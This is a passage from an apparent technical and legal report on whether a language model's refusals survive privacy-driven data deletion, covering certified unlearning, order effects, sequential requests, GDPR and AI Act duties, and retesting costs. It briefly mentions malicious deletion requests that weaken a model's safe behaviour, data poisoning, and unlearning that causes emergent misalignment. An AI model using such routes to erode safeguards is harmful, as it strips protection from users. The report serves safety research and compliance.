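A certificate about retraining covers the models that the training procedure can produce from the permitted datasets. An unlearning method instead modifies the old model, so it can produce weights that no retraining run would reach. The weight bounds of Sosnin and colleagues, for instance, enclose every result of retraining within the budget, but an unlearning update could move the weights outside them.

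Voting systems are an exception because their proof already assumes that the model for an affected shard votes as badly as possible. A developer could therefore use any unlearning method, even a poor one, on that model without losing the behavioural guarantee. The guarantee would fail if the update also changed layers that the other models share.

For a single model, certified unlearning provides the missing link. The earlier argument assumed that a retrained model never violates the alignment property. If the retrained model $R$ violates it with probability at most $p$, the same inequality limits the risk for the unlearned model $U$, where $V$ is again the set of models that violate the property:

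$$\Pr[U\in V]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in V]+\delta\le e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta.$$

With $p=1\%$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the limit is

$$2.718\times0.01+0.00001\approx0.027,$$

or about 2.7%. A retrained model that just meets the sample requirement's 99% probability could therefore miss it after unlearning. To stay below 1% with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the developer needs $p$ to be at most about 0.37%. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 brings the original limit down to 1.1%, while at $\varepsilon=5$ it exceeds 100% and is useless.

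Finding $p$ is difficult. A developer could estimate it by retraining many times without the deleted records, but unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. In practice, the developer has to take $p$ from a behavioural certificate calculated in advance for every permitted deletion. Certified unlearning therefore still needs the proposed certificate, but it can make the certificate useful to a company that cannot afford to retrain after each request.

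### Certified unlearning by noisy fine-tuning

Most certified methods need assumptions that neural networks do not meet, such as a convex loss, or constants that nobody can calculate for them. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid this by adding noise after the request arrives. Their main method first shrinks the model's weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most $C_0$. It then trains on the retained data for $T$ steps:

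$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\big(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on retained examples, which the method shortens to at most $C_1$. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero. None of these steps uses the deleted data, so each one can only blur what remains of their influence. Without the pull towards zero, the proof requires noise of

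$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\alpha T)^2.$$

Spreading the noise over more steps reduces the amount needed at each step until $T=C_0/(\alpha C_1)$, after which the amount per step rises again. After the noisy steps, the developer can fine-tune normally on the retained data without weakening the guarantee.

The proof places no conditions on the loss or on how the developer trained the original model. It does require access to the retained data, and the noisy steps must use plain gradient descent, not an optimiser that carries over information from earlier steps, such as Adam.

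Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a reference model retrained without the deleted data and then put through the same noisy steps. In the formula above, $p$ must therefore be the violation probability after retraining, noise and any final fine-tuning. A certificate for an ordinary retrained model does not give this probability.

The experiments used small image classifiers with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The largest network that the team unlearned in full had about 20,000 weights. Unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10 took three or four passes through the data to reach 30% accuracy, compared with six for retraining. Reaching 50% took 23 or 24 passes, compared with 30. The team also put a small three-layer network on top of a larger one that they had pretrained on public images and kept frozen. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, this setup reached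 60% accuracy in 32 passes, only two fewer than retraining.

Scaling this up to a chatbot looks very hard, because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. In one run with 20,000 weights, the noise at each step was nearly twice as long as $C_0$, the maximum length the method allows for the starting weights. With seven billion weights and the same settings, it would be about 1,000 times as long as $C_0$.

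That run may also have erased most of the old model. Accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps and then recovered quickly, which Koloskova and colleagues take as a sign that the model had kept useful information. But at their reported settings, $\alpha\lambda=0.5$, so each step halves the existing weights, and 30 steps shrink the original weights to about a billionth of their size. The recovery probably came mostly from the final fine-tuning. If a chatbot behaved the same way, it would have to relearn its refusals, so the retained data would need to include the safety examples.

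The small request filter described earlier is a more realistic use. If the developer used personal records to train only the filter and kept the underlying language model frozen, they would need to unlearn those records only from the filter.

Differentially private training is an alternative that needs no further work after a deletion request. Bourtoule and colleagues object that each record still has a small influence on the model, while their definition of unlearning requires none. In the CIFAR-100 test, the private model never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with the much weaker privacy setting of $\varepsilon=50$.

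### Why unlearning can depend on the order of training

Approximate methods need far less compute than retraining, but the theorem by Yu and colleagues shows why local ones, which use only the examples to be forgotten, may fail to match it. The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which updates the model to increase its loss on those examples.

The proof concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same datasets, A and B, but one sees A first and the other sees B first. Each stage keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the two models end up slightly different. Both then unlearn the same $k$ examples by gradient ascent. If $X$ contains the inputs of those examples and $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the models' weights after $t$ steps, subtracting one update from the other gives

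$$\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\Delta_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\alpha}{k}X^{\top}X.$$

The matrix $M$ stretches every direction that the forgotten examples affect, so any initial difference between the two models in those directions grows at each step. Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the squared difference between the models' predictions is at least a constant times $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where $\rho$ is a positive growth rate. With $\rho=0.1$, 50 steps multiply that lower bound by nearly 14,000. The two models therefore cannot both stay close to the retrained one.

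Yu and colleagues tested whether this also happens in five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics and refusals. The first three stayed in that order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. The researchers then used three local methods to unlearn the refusal data.

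In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last in training, judging by how far the probability of a refusal fell. The effect on mathematics also depended on the order. With gradient ascent, the change in test accuracy differed between orders by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 28 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Some models that gave almost the same answers before unlearning diverged within a few steps, so a developer can't choose a safe number of unlearning steps just by testing the model beforehand.

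Training order also affected how deeply a model forgot. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama two harmful answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six orders, and then made it unlearn one of the harmful answers. In four of the six orders, the other harmful answer stayed about as likely as before. A developer who uses unlearning to correct bad examples could remove one wording of a harmful answer and leave the behaviour in place.

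The theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training (such as SISA), or certified methods with more access or stronger assumptions. A method that accounts for the order of training could also fall outside it. But an approximate method is not reliable just because the theorem doesn't cover it. For example, adding retained data to gradient ascent puts it outside the theorem, but doesn't prove that the result matches retraining.

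### Blocking answers instead of changing the model

An output filter blocks answers that contain the person's data without changing the model. It is quick to install and easy to reverse. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) calls this behavioural suppression and warns that the data's influence may still be recoverable.

A filter is the safest way to preserve refusals, because if it can only replace an answer with a refusal, it cannot raise the harmful-response rate. But it removes nothing from the weights, so it may not satisfy the person who asked for erasure.

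### Many requests, one after another

A deletion method that works once may fail when a company uses it repeatedly. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the survey, tested up to 300 deletion requests in a row. With gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, a single deletion had little effect, but accuracy on the retained data fell rapidly within 25 requests. The company in the earlier example would receive that many in about two weeks.

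The researchers attribute this partly to overlap between requests. Different people's records contain many of the same ordinary words, and each update makes those words less likely. Their method, FIT, skips repeated text, chooses a gentler or stronger unlearning method for each request, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 300 requests. A copy fine-tuned only on the retained data stands in for full retraining.

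| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Match with the reference on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 66.0 | 58.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 62.2 | 47.1 | 0.48 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 0.71 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a score of 24.4 is no better than guessing. FIT kept nearly all of the model's general ability, but its match with the reference fell from 0.88 after 60 requests to 0.71 after 300. A developer who looked only at the general tests would have missed that decline. The published comparisons do not include refusal rates. Removing the Tulu 3 safety data barely changed general skills, so good scores on general tests are weak evidence that refusals survived.

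Exact methods do not accumulate errors of this kind, because each new model matches one retrained on the remaining data. The guarantee of Koloskova and colleagues should not weaken from one deletion request to the next either, because their proof allows any starting weights. The proof does assume that people do not choose later requests in response to earlier results.

Even so, the chance of having released at least one bad model grows with each release. If each unlearned model has up to a 2.7% chance of violating the alignment property, a company that releases one a month has up to a 33% chance of at least one violation in a year. A rule should therefore specify whether its 99% requirement applies to each release or to the whole period between certifications.

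### What is missing on refusals after privacy deletions

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how often a language model refuses harmful requests before and after an ordinary privacy deletion. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers work up to August 2026. For privacy requests, it prioritises checking whether the data are gone, whether the removal reached every copy, and whether someone could recover the data. Elsewhere it recommends retesting safety after an update, but its priorities for privacy requests don't include checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

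The closest measurements come from unlearning safety-related data rather than personal data. *DualOptim+* (2026) reports both safety and needless refusals after unlearning examples about safety. Its best method still refused 28% of the time on a test of needless refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that removing refusals on one subject could also cause misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Further training on a small amount of retained data from the affected subjects largely repaired the damage. Unlearning can therefore have wide side effects, but deleting personal data, such as a home address, is very different from removing refusals.

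The closest evidence on removing personal data is the Tulu 3 experiment, in which removing all the WildChat conversations slightly improved safety. But that experiment involved retraining the model, so it can't show how an unlearning method would have affected safety.

The claim that privacy unlearning leaves refusals intact is mostly a guess until someone tests it directly. A researcher could fine-tune twelve models on the full Tulu 3 data and twelve without the records of several hundred users, then apply an unlearning method to the first twelve and compare the two groups' harmful-response rates. At $340 a run, the 24 training runs would cost only about $8,000.

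### Checking that requests are genuine

Song, Kim and colleagues showed in *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025) that malicious deletion requests can weaken a language model's safe behaviour. A company should therefore check that each request concerns a real training record and comes from someone entitled to have it removed.

Many unlearning methods assume that the data submitted for deletion were in the training set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, found that image classifiers could lose nearly all their accuracy when this assumption was false. False records that closely resemble real ones are hard to detect, and none of the six checks in the paper could catch them without also rejecting many valid requests.

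A simpler option for a company with good records is to use the deletion request only to find the person's data, for instance by account number, and then delete its own stored copy without training on what the person submitted. Retraining and SISA already work this way, since a request for a record that was never in the data changes nothing. The noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues also uses only retained data for training.

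Such checks cannot stop people from withdrawing genuine records that the model's refusals happen to depend on, so the deletion budget must still allow for their removal.

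## What privacy and AI law asks of a trained model

Deleting a person's conversations from a company's storage does not remove them from a chatbot already trained on them, and privacy law can require the company to do both. If the company had no right to train on the data, an authority may order it to withdraw the model. A certificate about refusals helps more with some of these duties than with others.

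| Duty | When it arises | What a refusal certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored records | Someone makes a valid request | Shows that refusals would survive retraining without them |
| Remove personal data from the model | Someone could extract the data from the model | Very little by itself |
| Withdraw the model | The company trained it unlawfully | May support retraining as a milder remedy |

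### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. These include cases where the company no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully, where the person has withdrawn the consent the company relied on, and where the person has objected and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if requests are complex or numerous, so it can't save up requests until a yearly recertification.

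Article 17 makes exceptions for purposes such as free expression, legal obligations, research and legal claims, but not for keeping a chatbot safe. A company might argue that it has a legal obligation to keep its model safe, but it would have to show that this obligation requires keeping the person's records. A certificate would count against that argument, because it proves that the model stays safe without those records.

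People can also have incorrect data corrected. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, published an expert report on both rights, *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (2025). The report treats a correction as an erasure followed by the addition of new data, so a certificate limited to deletions does not cover corrections.

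### When a model contains personal data

The right to erasure extends to a model only if the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or accidentally. Authorities decide case by case, considering every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

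The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so nobody can demand erasure from it. But the EDPB's secretariat warned in a 2025 presentation that "the bar is high" for a model to count as anonymous.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, the authority chooses the remedy. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) lists the options under the opinion, which range from a fine to erasing the whole dataset or the model. Before ordering a model erased, the authority has to consider whether this is proportionate, and retraining may be an alternative. A certificate could help, because a company that can show its model's refusals would survive retraining has a better case for keeping a corrected version. However, the unlawful data would have to fit within the certificate's deletion budget, and an entire collection rarely will.

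Companies that deploy someone else's model also have a duty. The EDPB expects them to check that the developer did not use personal data unlawfully, and to check more thoroughly when the risks are higher. A behavioural certificate contains no information about whether the data was used lawfully.

### The draft guidelines on web scraping

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a consultation version of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the EDPB accepts that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. This counts against companies that rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its interests. A company can improve its position by offering an opt-out, deleting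 or anonymising data as soon as possible, and limiting what the model memorises.

The guidelines also cover sensitive data, such as health information, that a company collects by accident. The company should filter out such data before collection and delete any that it later finds or is asked to remove. It should test during development whether the model reveals such data, and keep monitoring the model's answers after release. The EDPB mentions unlearning only as a possible future alternative to retraining, which suggests that it does not yet consider unlearning methods reliable.

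These guidelines cover data from outside sources, so they do not apply to a chatbot company that trains on its own users' conversations, although the GDPR still does. The guidelines are also not final. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB's consultation page lists only the first version. The EDPB took a year to finalize *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) after releasing the consultation draft. At that pace, the scraping guidelines would become final in mid-2027.

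Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises relying on output filters, because the data stay in the model's weights. The EDPB borrowed part of its reasoning from a court case about search engines, but a search engine can remove a result for one person and check that it is gone. The commentary argues that nobody can do this with a trained model, so companies will comply mainly by documenting their precautions. A certificate could be part of that documentation, as long as the company does not present proof about refusals as proof about personal data.

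### What the Irish regulator expects

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Much of this supervision happens in voluntary discussions before a company starts using personal data, when the regulator can influence the design. This is also the best time to decide how to divide the data into shards and whether to use synthetic refusal examples, since changing either later means retraining.

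On 4 December 2026 the regulator published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. Several companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could read, but have now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It also told companies not to train on sensitive data unless they fully comply with the law, and reminded people that they can opt out of training.

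A company that had already trained on private messages might have had to delete all of them at once, which would have far exceeded a removal budget of 500. A developer therefore needs to settle which kinds of data it may use before it calculates a certificate.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are not yet law. EU governments agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text will follow.

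The Commission proposed Article 88c on when companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Governments opposed it in April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October they had brought it back as Article 88bis. Under this version, Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies would not need consent, but would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights and respect the right to object. Training data would be allowed to contain sensitive information only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

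The Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. The governments' version relies on the existing right in Article 21, under which people must generally give reasons relating to their own situation and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. An unconditional right would probably lead to more deletions, so companies would need a larger deletion budget.

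Governments left the definition of personal data unchanged but added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code or similar substitute replaces a person's name. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people it describes. A developer that bought pseudonymised records might then receive no valid erasure requests for them, so its deletion class would shrink.

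The Commission argues that the package would make the law clearer and cut costs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. In September 2026, before Article 88c returned, industry groups argued in *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that businesses needed an explicit article because countries might otherwise interpret the law differently.

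Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is much more critical. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises the conclusions of a paper he wrote in October. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of a proposal to change the definition of personal data, but warns that attempts to revive it continue and that the change would fundamentally undermine data protection. He also expects other proposals to weaken people's rights to information, to object and to an effective remedy. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the safeguards in Article 88bis add nothing because they would apply anyway.

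If Korff is right, fewer people could withdraw their data. Developers could get a certificate more easily, but their models would be no more robust.

### Robustness under the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer than any other current law to requiring stability under data changes. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

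These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU institutions agreed in May to change the rules for high-risk systems (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026) and gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

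Article 15 could support a requirement for robustness against poisoning. A certificate for $k$ added or removed examples is a measure against poisoning, and technical standards could include it as one way to comply. But the law requires appropriate measures rather than proof, so a developer could argue that screening the data and testing the model are enough.

The case for deletions is weaker, because a user who exercises a legal right is not an attacker. A regulator would have to rely on the duty to perform consistently, and argue that a system breaches it if its safe behaviour disappears after routine retraining. This interpretation is plausible but untested. Refusals would also have to count as part of a system's accuracy or robustness, but many high-risk systems, such as a tool that ranks job applications, rarely need to refuse anything.

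A certificate might help a developer avoid repeating a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change does not count as substantial if the developer planned for it in the original assessment. A developer could plan for retraining after up to 500 deletions and use the certificate as evidence that the system would still comply. This is an inference from the Act's definition of substantial modification, and the certificate would have to cover every requirement that retraining might affect.

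An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system just because someone might ask it about nerve agents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, but these duties do not specify a number of deletions either.

### Model deletion in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it imposed a similar remedy on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

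Those orders covered models that the companies had developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Under that wording, a developer would have to delete its model even if it proved that the data had no effect on the model's behaviour. With a voting system, the developer might be able to delete only the models whose shards contained the data, though the FTC could argue that the whole system depends on them. The orders came from settlements, so they bind only the companies concerned and do not create a general right to have models deleted.

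The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents have a business delete personal information it collected from them, normally within 45 days. Since January 2025 the law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. The right to deletion can therefore extend to a model, but the law does not specify whether the business must retrain the model, use unlearning or filter its answers. Because the wording refers to what a system can output, a reliable filter may do more to satisfy the law in California than it would under the EDPB's test, which also considers direct extraction from the model.

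California's Delete Act applies to data brokers, businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Residents can use a single state website to ask every registered broker to delete their records, and since August 2026 brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days. An AI developer that is also a broker will probably have to delete data in large batches. Another state law has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. Neither law requires a model to remain safe after a deletion.

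### Does a certificate show that personal data are gone?

Some certificates support a claim of anonymity. Differential privacy, for example, limits an attacker's chance of extracting a secret. Suppose a web page contains the six-digit code for someone's front door. An attacker who queries a model trained without the page has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. For a model trained with the page, the chance is at most

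$$e^{\varepsilon}\times10^{-6}+\delta.$$

For a page that fills one training sequence, VaultGemma's settings give a limit of about 7.4 in a million, which an authority might well consider insignificant. If the page appears seven times, the limit exceeds 100% and the guarantee provides no protection. A company that claims anonymity on this basis therefore has to show how often each person's data appear in the training set.

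A certificate about refusals provides no such protection. A model could meet it and still recite a user's home address to anyone who asks.

Output stability is usually too strict for safety but is more useful for privacy. Suppose 20 models vote on a question about Maria's address, and 18 refuse while 2 answer. If all of Maria's records are in one shard, deleting them can change at most one vote. The system would have refused without them, so the refusal reveals nothing from them.

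This proof covers only that question. The model trained on Maria's shard may still have memorised the address, and someone who obtained its weights might be able to extract it. The EDPB's test covers direct extraction as well as queries, so certified answers do not make the underlying models anonymous.

A certificate could also create a legal problem for a company that relies on legitimate interest. The company has to show that it needs the personal data, but a certificate for 500 deletions proves that it could remove any 500 records and the model would still pass its safety test. An authority might ask why the company collected them. The company could reply that the model's other abilities depend on them, or that the certificate does not cover removing more than 500. Its position would be stronger if it had used synthetic refusal examples, since the EDPB's draft guidelines encourage companies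 to consider synthetic data.

### Keeping deleted data to check a certificate

To recalculate a certificate, an auditor needs the data behind it, but after an erasure request the company should no longer have all of that data. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits companies to the personal data they need, and a separate principle limits how long they may keep it. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean for* (2026) explains that the EDPB applies minimisation from before collection through to a model's output. Companies can keep data they need for legal claims, but this exception probably doesn't justify keeping every record that people ask them to delete in case someone later questions a certificate.

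In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping written transcripts of children's conversations with Alexa after parents had asked the company to delete the recordings. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and the settlement barred it from creating or improving its products with voice data covered by deletion requests. A company that kept deleted conversations to check its model's safety would at least risk a similar complaint.

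A company does not need to keep deleted records to rely on a certificate. If an auditor checks the certificate before any deletions, it stays valid until the deletions use up the budget, so the company only needs to keep the auditor's report and an accurate count of deletions. It can calculate the next certificate from the remaining data. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this documentation only has to describe the training data and does not have to include copies of individual records.

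Old models can cause the same conflict as old data. If someone could extract a deleted record from an earlier version, keeping that version for comparison means keeping the personal data. This also applies to the intermediate versions that SISA saves, so the company has to delete every version trained on the record. A list of digital fingerprints of the deleted records would help an auditor verify the count, but fingerprints that the company can link to people may also be personal data.

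A company that wants to compare a model trained with a record to one trained without it has to do so before erasing the record. After a deletion request, it has about a month to run such experiments, and it still needs a legal basis for using the data this way. It is safer to run these experiments before release, on data that nobody has asked the company to delete.

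## Testing and data separation as cheaper substitutes

A company without a certificate can still reduce the risk that a deletion weakens its model's refusals. It can test each retrained model before release, try out deletions in advance, or teach refusal with examples that are not subject to users' deletion requests. It can also combine these measures.

### Testing the model again after each deletion

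Suppose the company draws 3,000 harmful prompts at random and independently from a large pool, and the retrained model refuses all of them. If the model complied with a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of seeing no violation would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx0.001,$$

so the company can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%.

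For a 1% threshold, 299 prompts without a violation would be enough, but a test that small often fails good models. A model that complies with 0.5% of prompts has only a 22% chance of passing. With 3,000 prompts, the company can allow up to 20 violations and still show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and the same model would pass about 92% of the time.

The result applies only to that model and to prompts like those in the pool. If the company made its 3,000 prompts by rewording 300 requests ten times each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent prompts, which would put the limit near 1%. If the judge misses half of all violations, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Rare requests are a bigger problem. If one prompt in 10,000 asks how to disable a hospital's backup generator, the test has a 74% chance of containing no such prompt, and the model could then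 comply with every such request and still pass.

A company can also retrain with new seeds until a model passes the test by chance. If every retrained model complies with 0.1% of prompts, each has a 5% chance of passing, so the company will more likely than not get a pass within 14 attempts. A rule should therefore require the company to report failed attempts.

Repeating the same tests reveals real losses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour. The tests compared generations of models, but a company could use the same method after deleting training data.

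The drawback is that the company learns about a failure only after it has paid for retraining, and it has about a month to answer the erasure request. It can't restore the deleted records, though it can write new refusal examples and train again.

### When laboratories promise to test again

OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU's code of practice all tie new risk assessments to changes in a model, but none of the triggers below mentions removing training data.

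Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company updates its safety report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. One example is that "the model's capabilities materially change through further post-training". A model that has lost some refusals may be no more capable than before, so it fits the general condition better than the example, but the company would first have to notice the loss. The framework lists "the release of an updated model" as a possible occasion for lighter tests, but these are optional. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* calls for capability tests during development and before deployment, but a model could lose refusals and still get the same scores on them.

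The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their AI Act duties. Its broader trigger is that "the model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". Propensities presumably include a tendency to refuse. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish a full new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Retraining after an erasure request is deliberate, but the developer still has to judge whether the change is material, which is hard to do without testing.

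A developer that follows the code could use it to make additional commitments. The code requires the developer to choose when to run lighter tests, and the developer could choose to run them whenever it retrains a model after a deletion. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail, which could include losing more than a set number of refusal examples. However, the experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so most companies that fine-tune a chatbot would fall outside it.

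The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A retrained model of equal ability would not be analysed until the next regular risk report, which comes every three to six months. In 2025, Anthropic proposed a US law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". It is unclear whether retraining without 500 records would count as a substantial modification.

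### Trying out random deletions before release

A trial before release can give earlier warning. The developer removes 500 random records from the deletion class, retrains with a new seed and tests the result, then repeats this with a fresh random set each time. If 5% of such deletions led to a failure, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be

$$0.95^{59}\approx0.048.$$

If a developer tests 59 random deletions and all of them pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that another random deletion has less than a 5% chance of failing. This holds only for deletions of the same size, drawn in the same way from the same data.

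Reaching the sample requirement's limit of 1% would take the roughly 300 retrainings calculated earlier. A good procedure can also fail the trial by chance, since one with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing 59 times in a row. The developer could instead plan for 93 retrainings and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence and raises the chance of passing to 76%. The developer has to choose the plan before starting, because adding runs after a failure weakens the evidence.

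None of this protects against chosen deletions. Suppose a model's refusals depend on 500 records from one group of contractors, and the deletion class contains 200,000 records. A random deletion of 500 removes about one of the group's records on average and almost never more than ten. All 59 models would still learn from at least 490 of the group's records and pass, but if the contractors withdrew together, the model would lose all 500. The trial estimates the share of possible deletions that are dangerous, which can be tiny even if those deletions are the ones people are most likely to request.

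In the bad-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the examples they kept.

The developer should therefore add some deletions picked by data attribution, and may not need to predict exactly which questions a deletion will affect. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering by influence scores calculated from half of their test questions worked about as well on the full set as filtering by scores from all the questions. It also makes sense to try removing records that people might withdraw together, such as everything from one supplier or one community of users.

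These extra trials can find real weaknesses, but they can't rule out others. Huang and colleagues warn that their search for influential votes can miss other sets of votes that would change the ranking. The risk is probably greater for a language model, because its training is noisier and its refusals may depend on redundant examples.

### What the trial costs

Repeating only post-training makes the trial much cheaper, but the trial then covers only deletions from post-training data. The earlier estimate of $440,000 for Olmo 3's post-training includes experiments that a developer would not have to repeat in each trial. For instance, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the model at four learning rates, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours per run. At $2 per GPU-hour, one of those runs costs about $18,000. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, and cost about $54,000 if it used 224 GPUs,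 as a later extension did. One trial would then cost about $72,000, plus the cost of preference optimisation.

Two other sources help show the range of training compute and cost. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records about 17,205 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning, not counting discarded runs. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning EvoLM, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 500,000 examples costs about $100.

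| Model | What each trial repeats | One trial | 59 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM 4B | Fine-tuning | $100 | $5,900 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Fine-tuning | $340 | $20,000 |
| Indic-first model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | $36,000 | $2.1 million |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | One fine-tuning run and reinforcement learning | $72,000 | $4.3 million |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | All post-training, including experiments | $440,000 | $26 million |

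The fourth row assumes that the developer keeps the same training settings after a deletion. Ten chosen deletions with three seeds each would add 30 runs, or about $2.2 million at that row's price. Ettinger and colleagues later continued their reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, and repeating that would add about $226,000 to every trial. Including pretraining in the trial would cost about $1.5 million for EvoLM and $160 million for Olmo 3.

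### Keeping safety examples out of the deletion class

Data separation means teaching refusal only with examples that the company generated or licensed, and recording where each one came from. If those examples contain no personal data, erasure requests cannot apply to them. The model might still stop refusing after other data is removed, because removing ordinary conversations from the training data can affect safety too.

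The company can get a stronger guarantee by separating the components as well as the data. Suppose it trains a request filter only on protected examples, using a frozen language model that never learned from users' conversations. Deleting conversations and retraining the chatbot then leaves the filter unchanged. If the filter always gives the same decision for the same prompt and blocks 99% of the listed harmful requests today, it will block the same requests afterwards, and the system will still meet a 1% threshold. The design therefore amounts to a certificate that holds for any number of deleted conversations.

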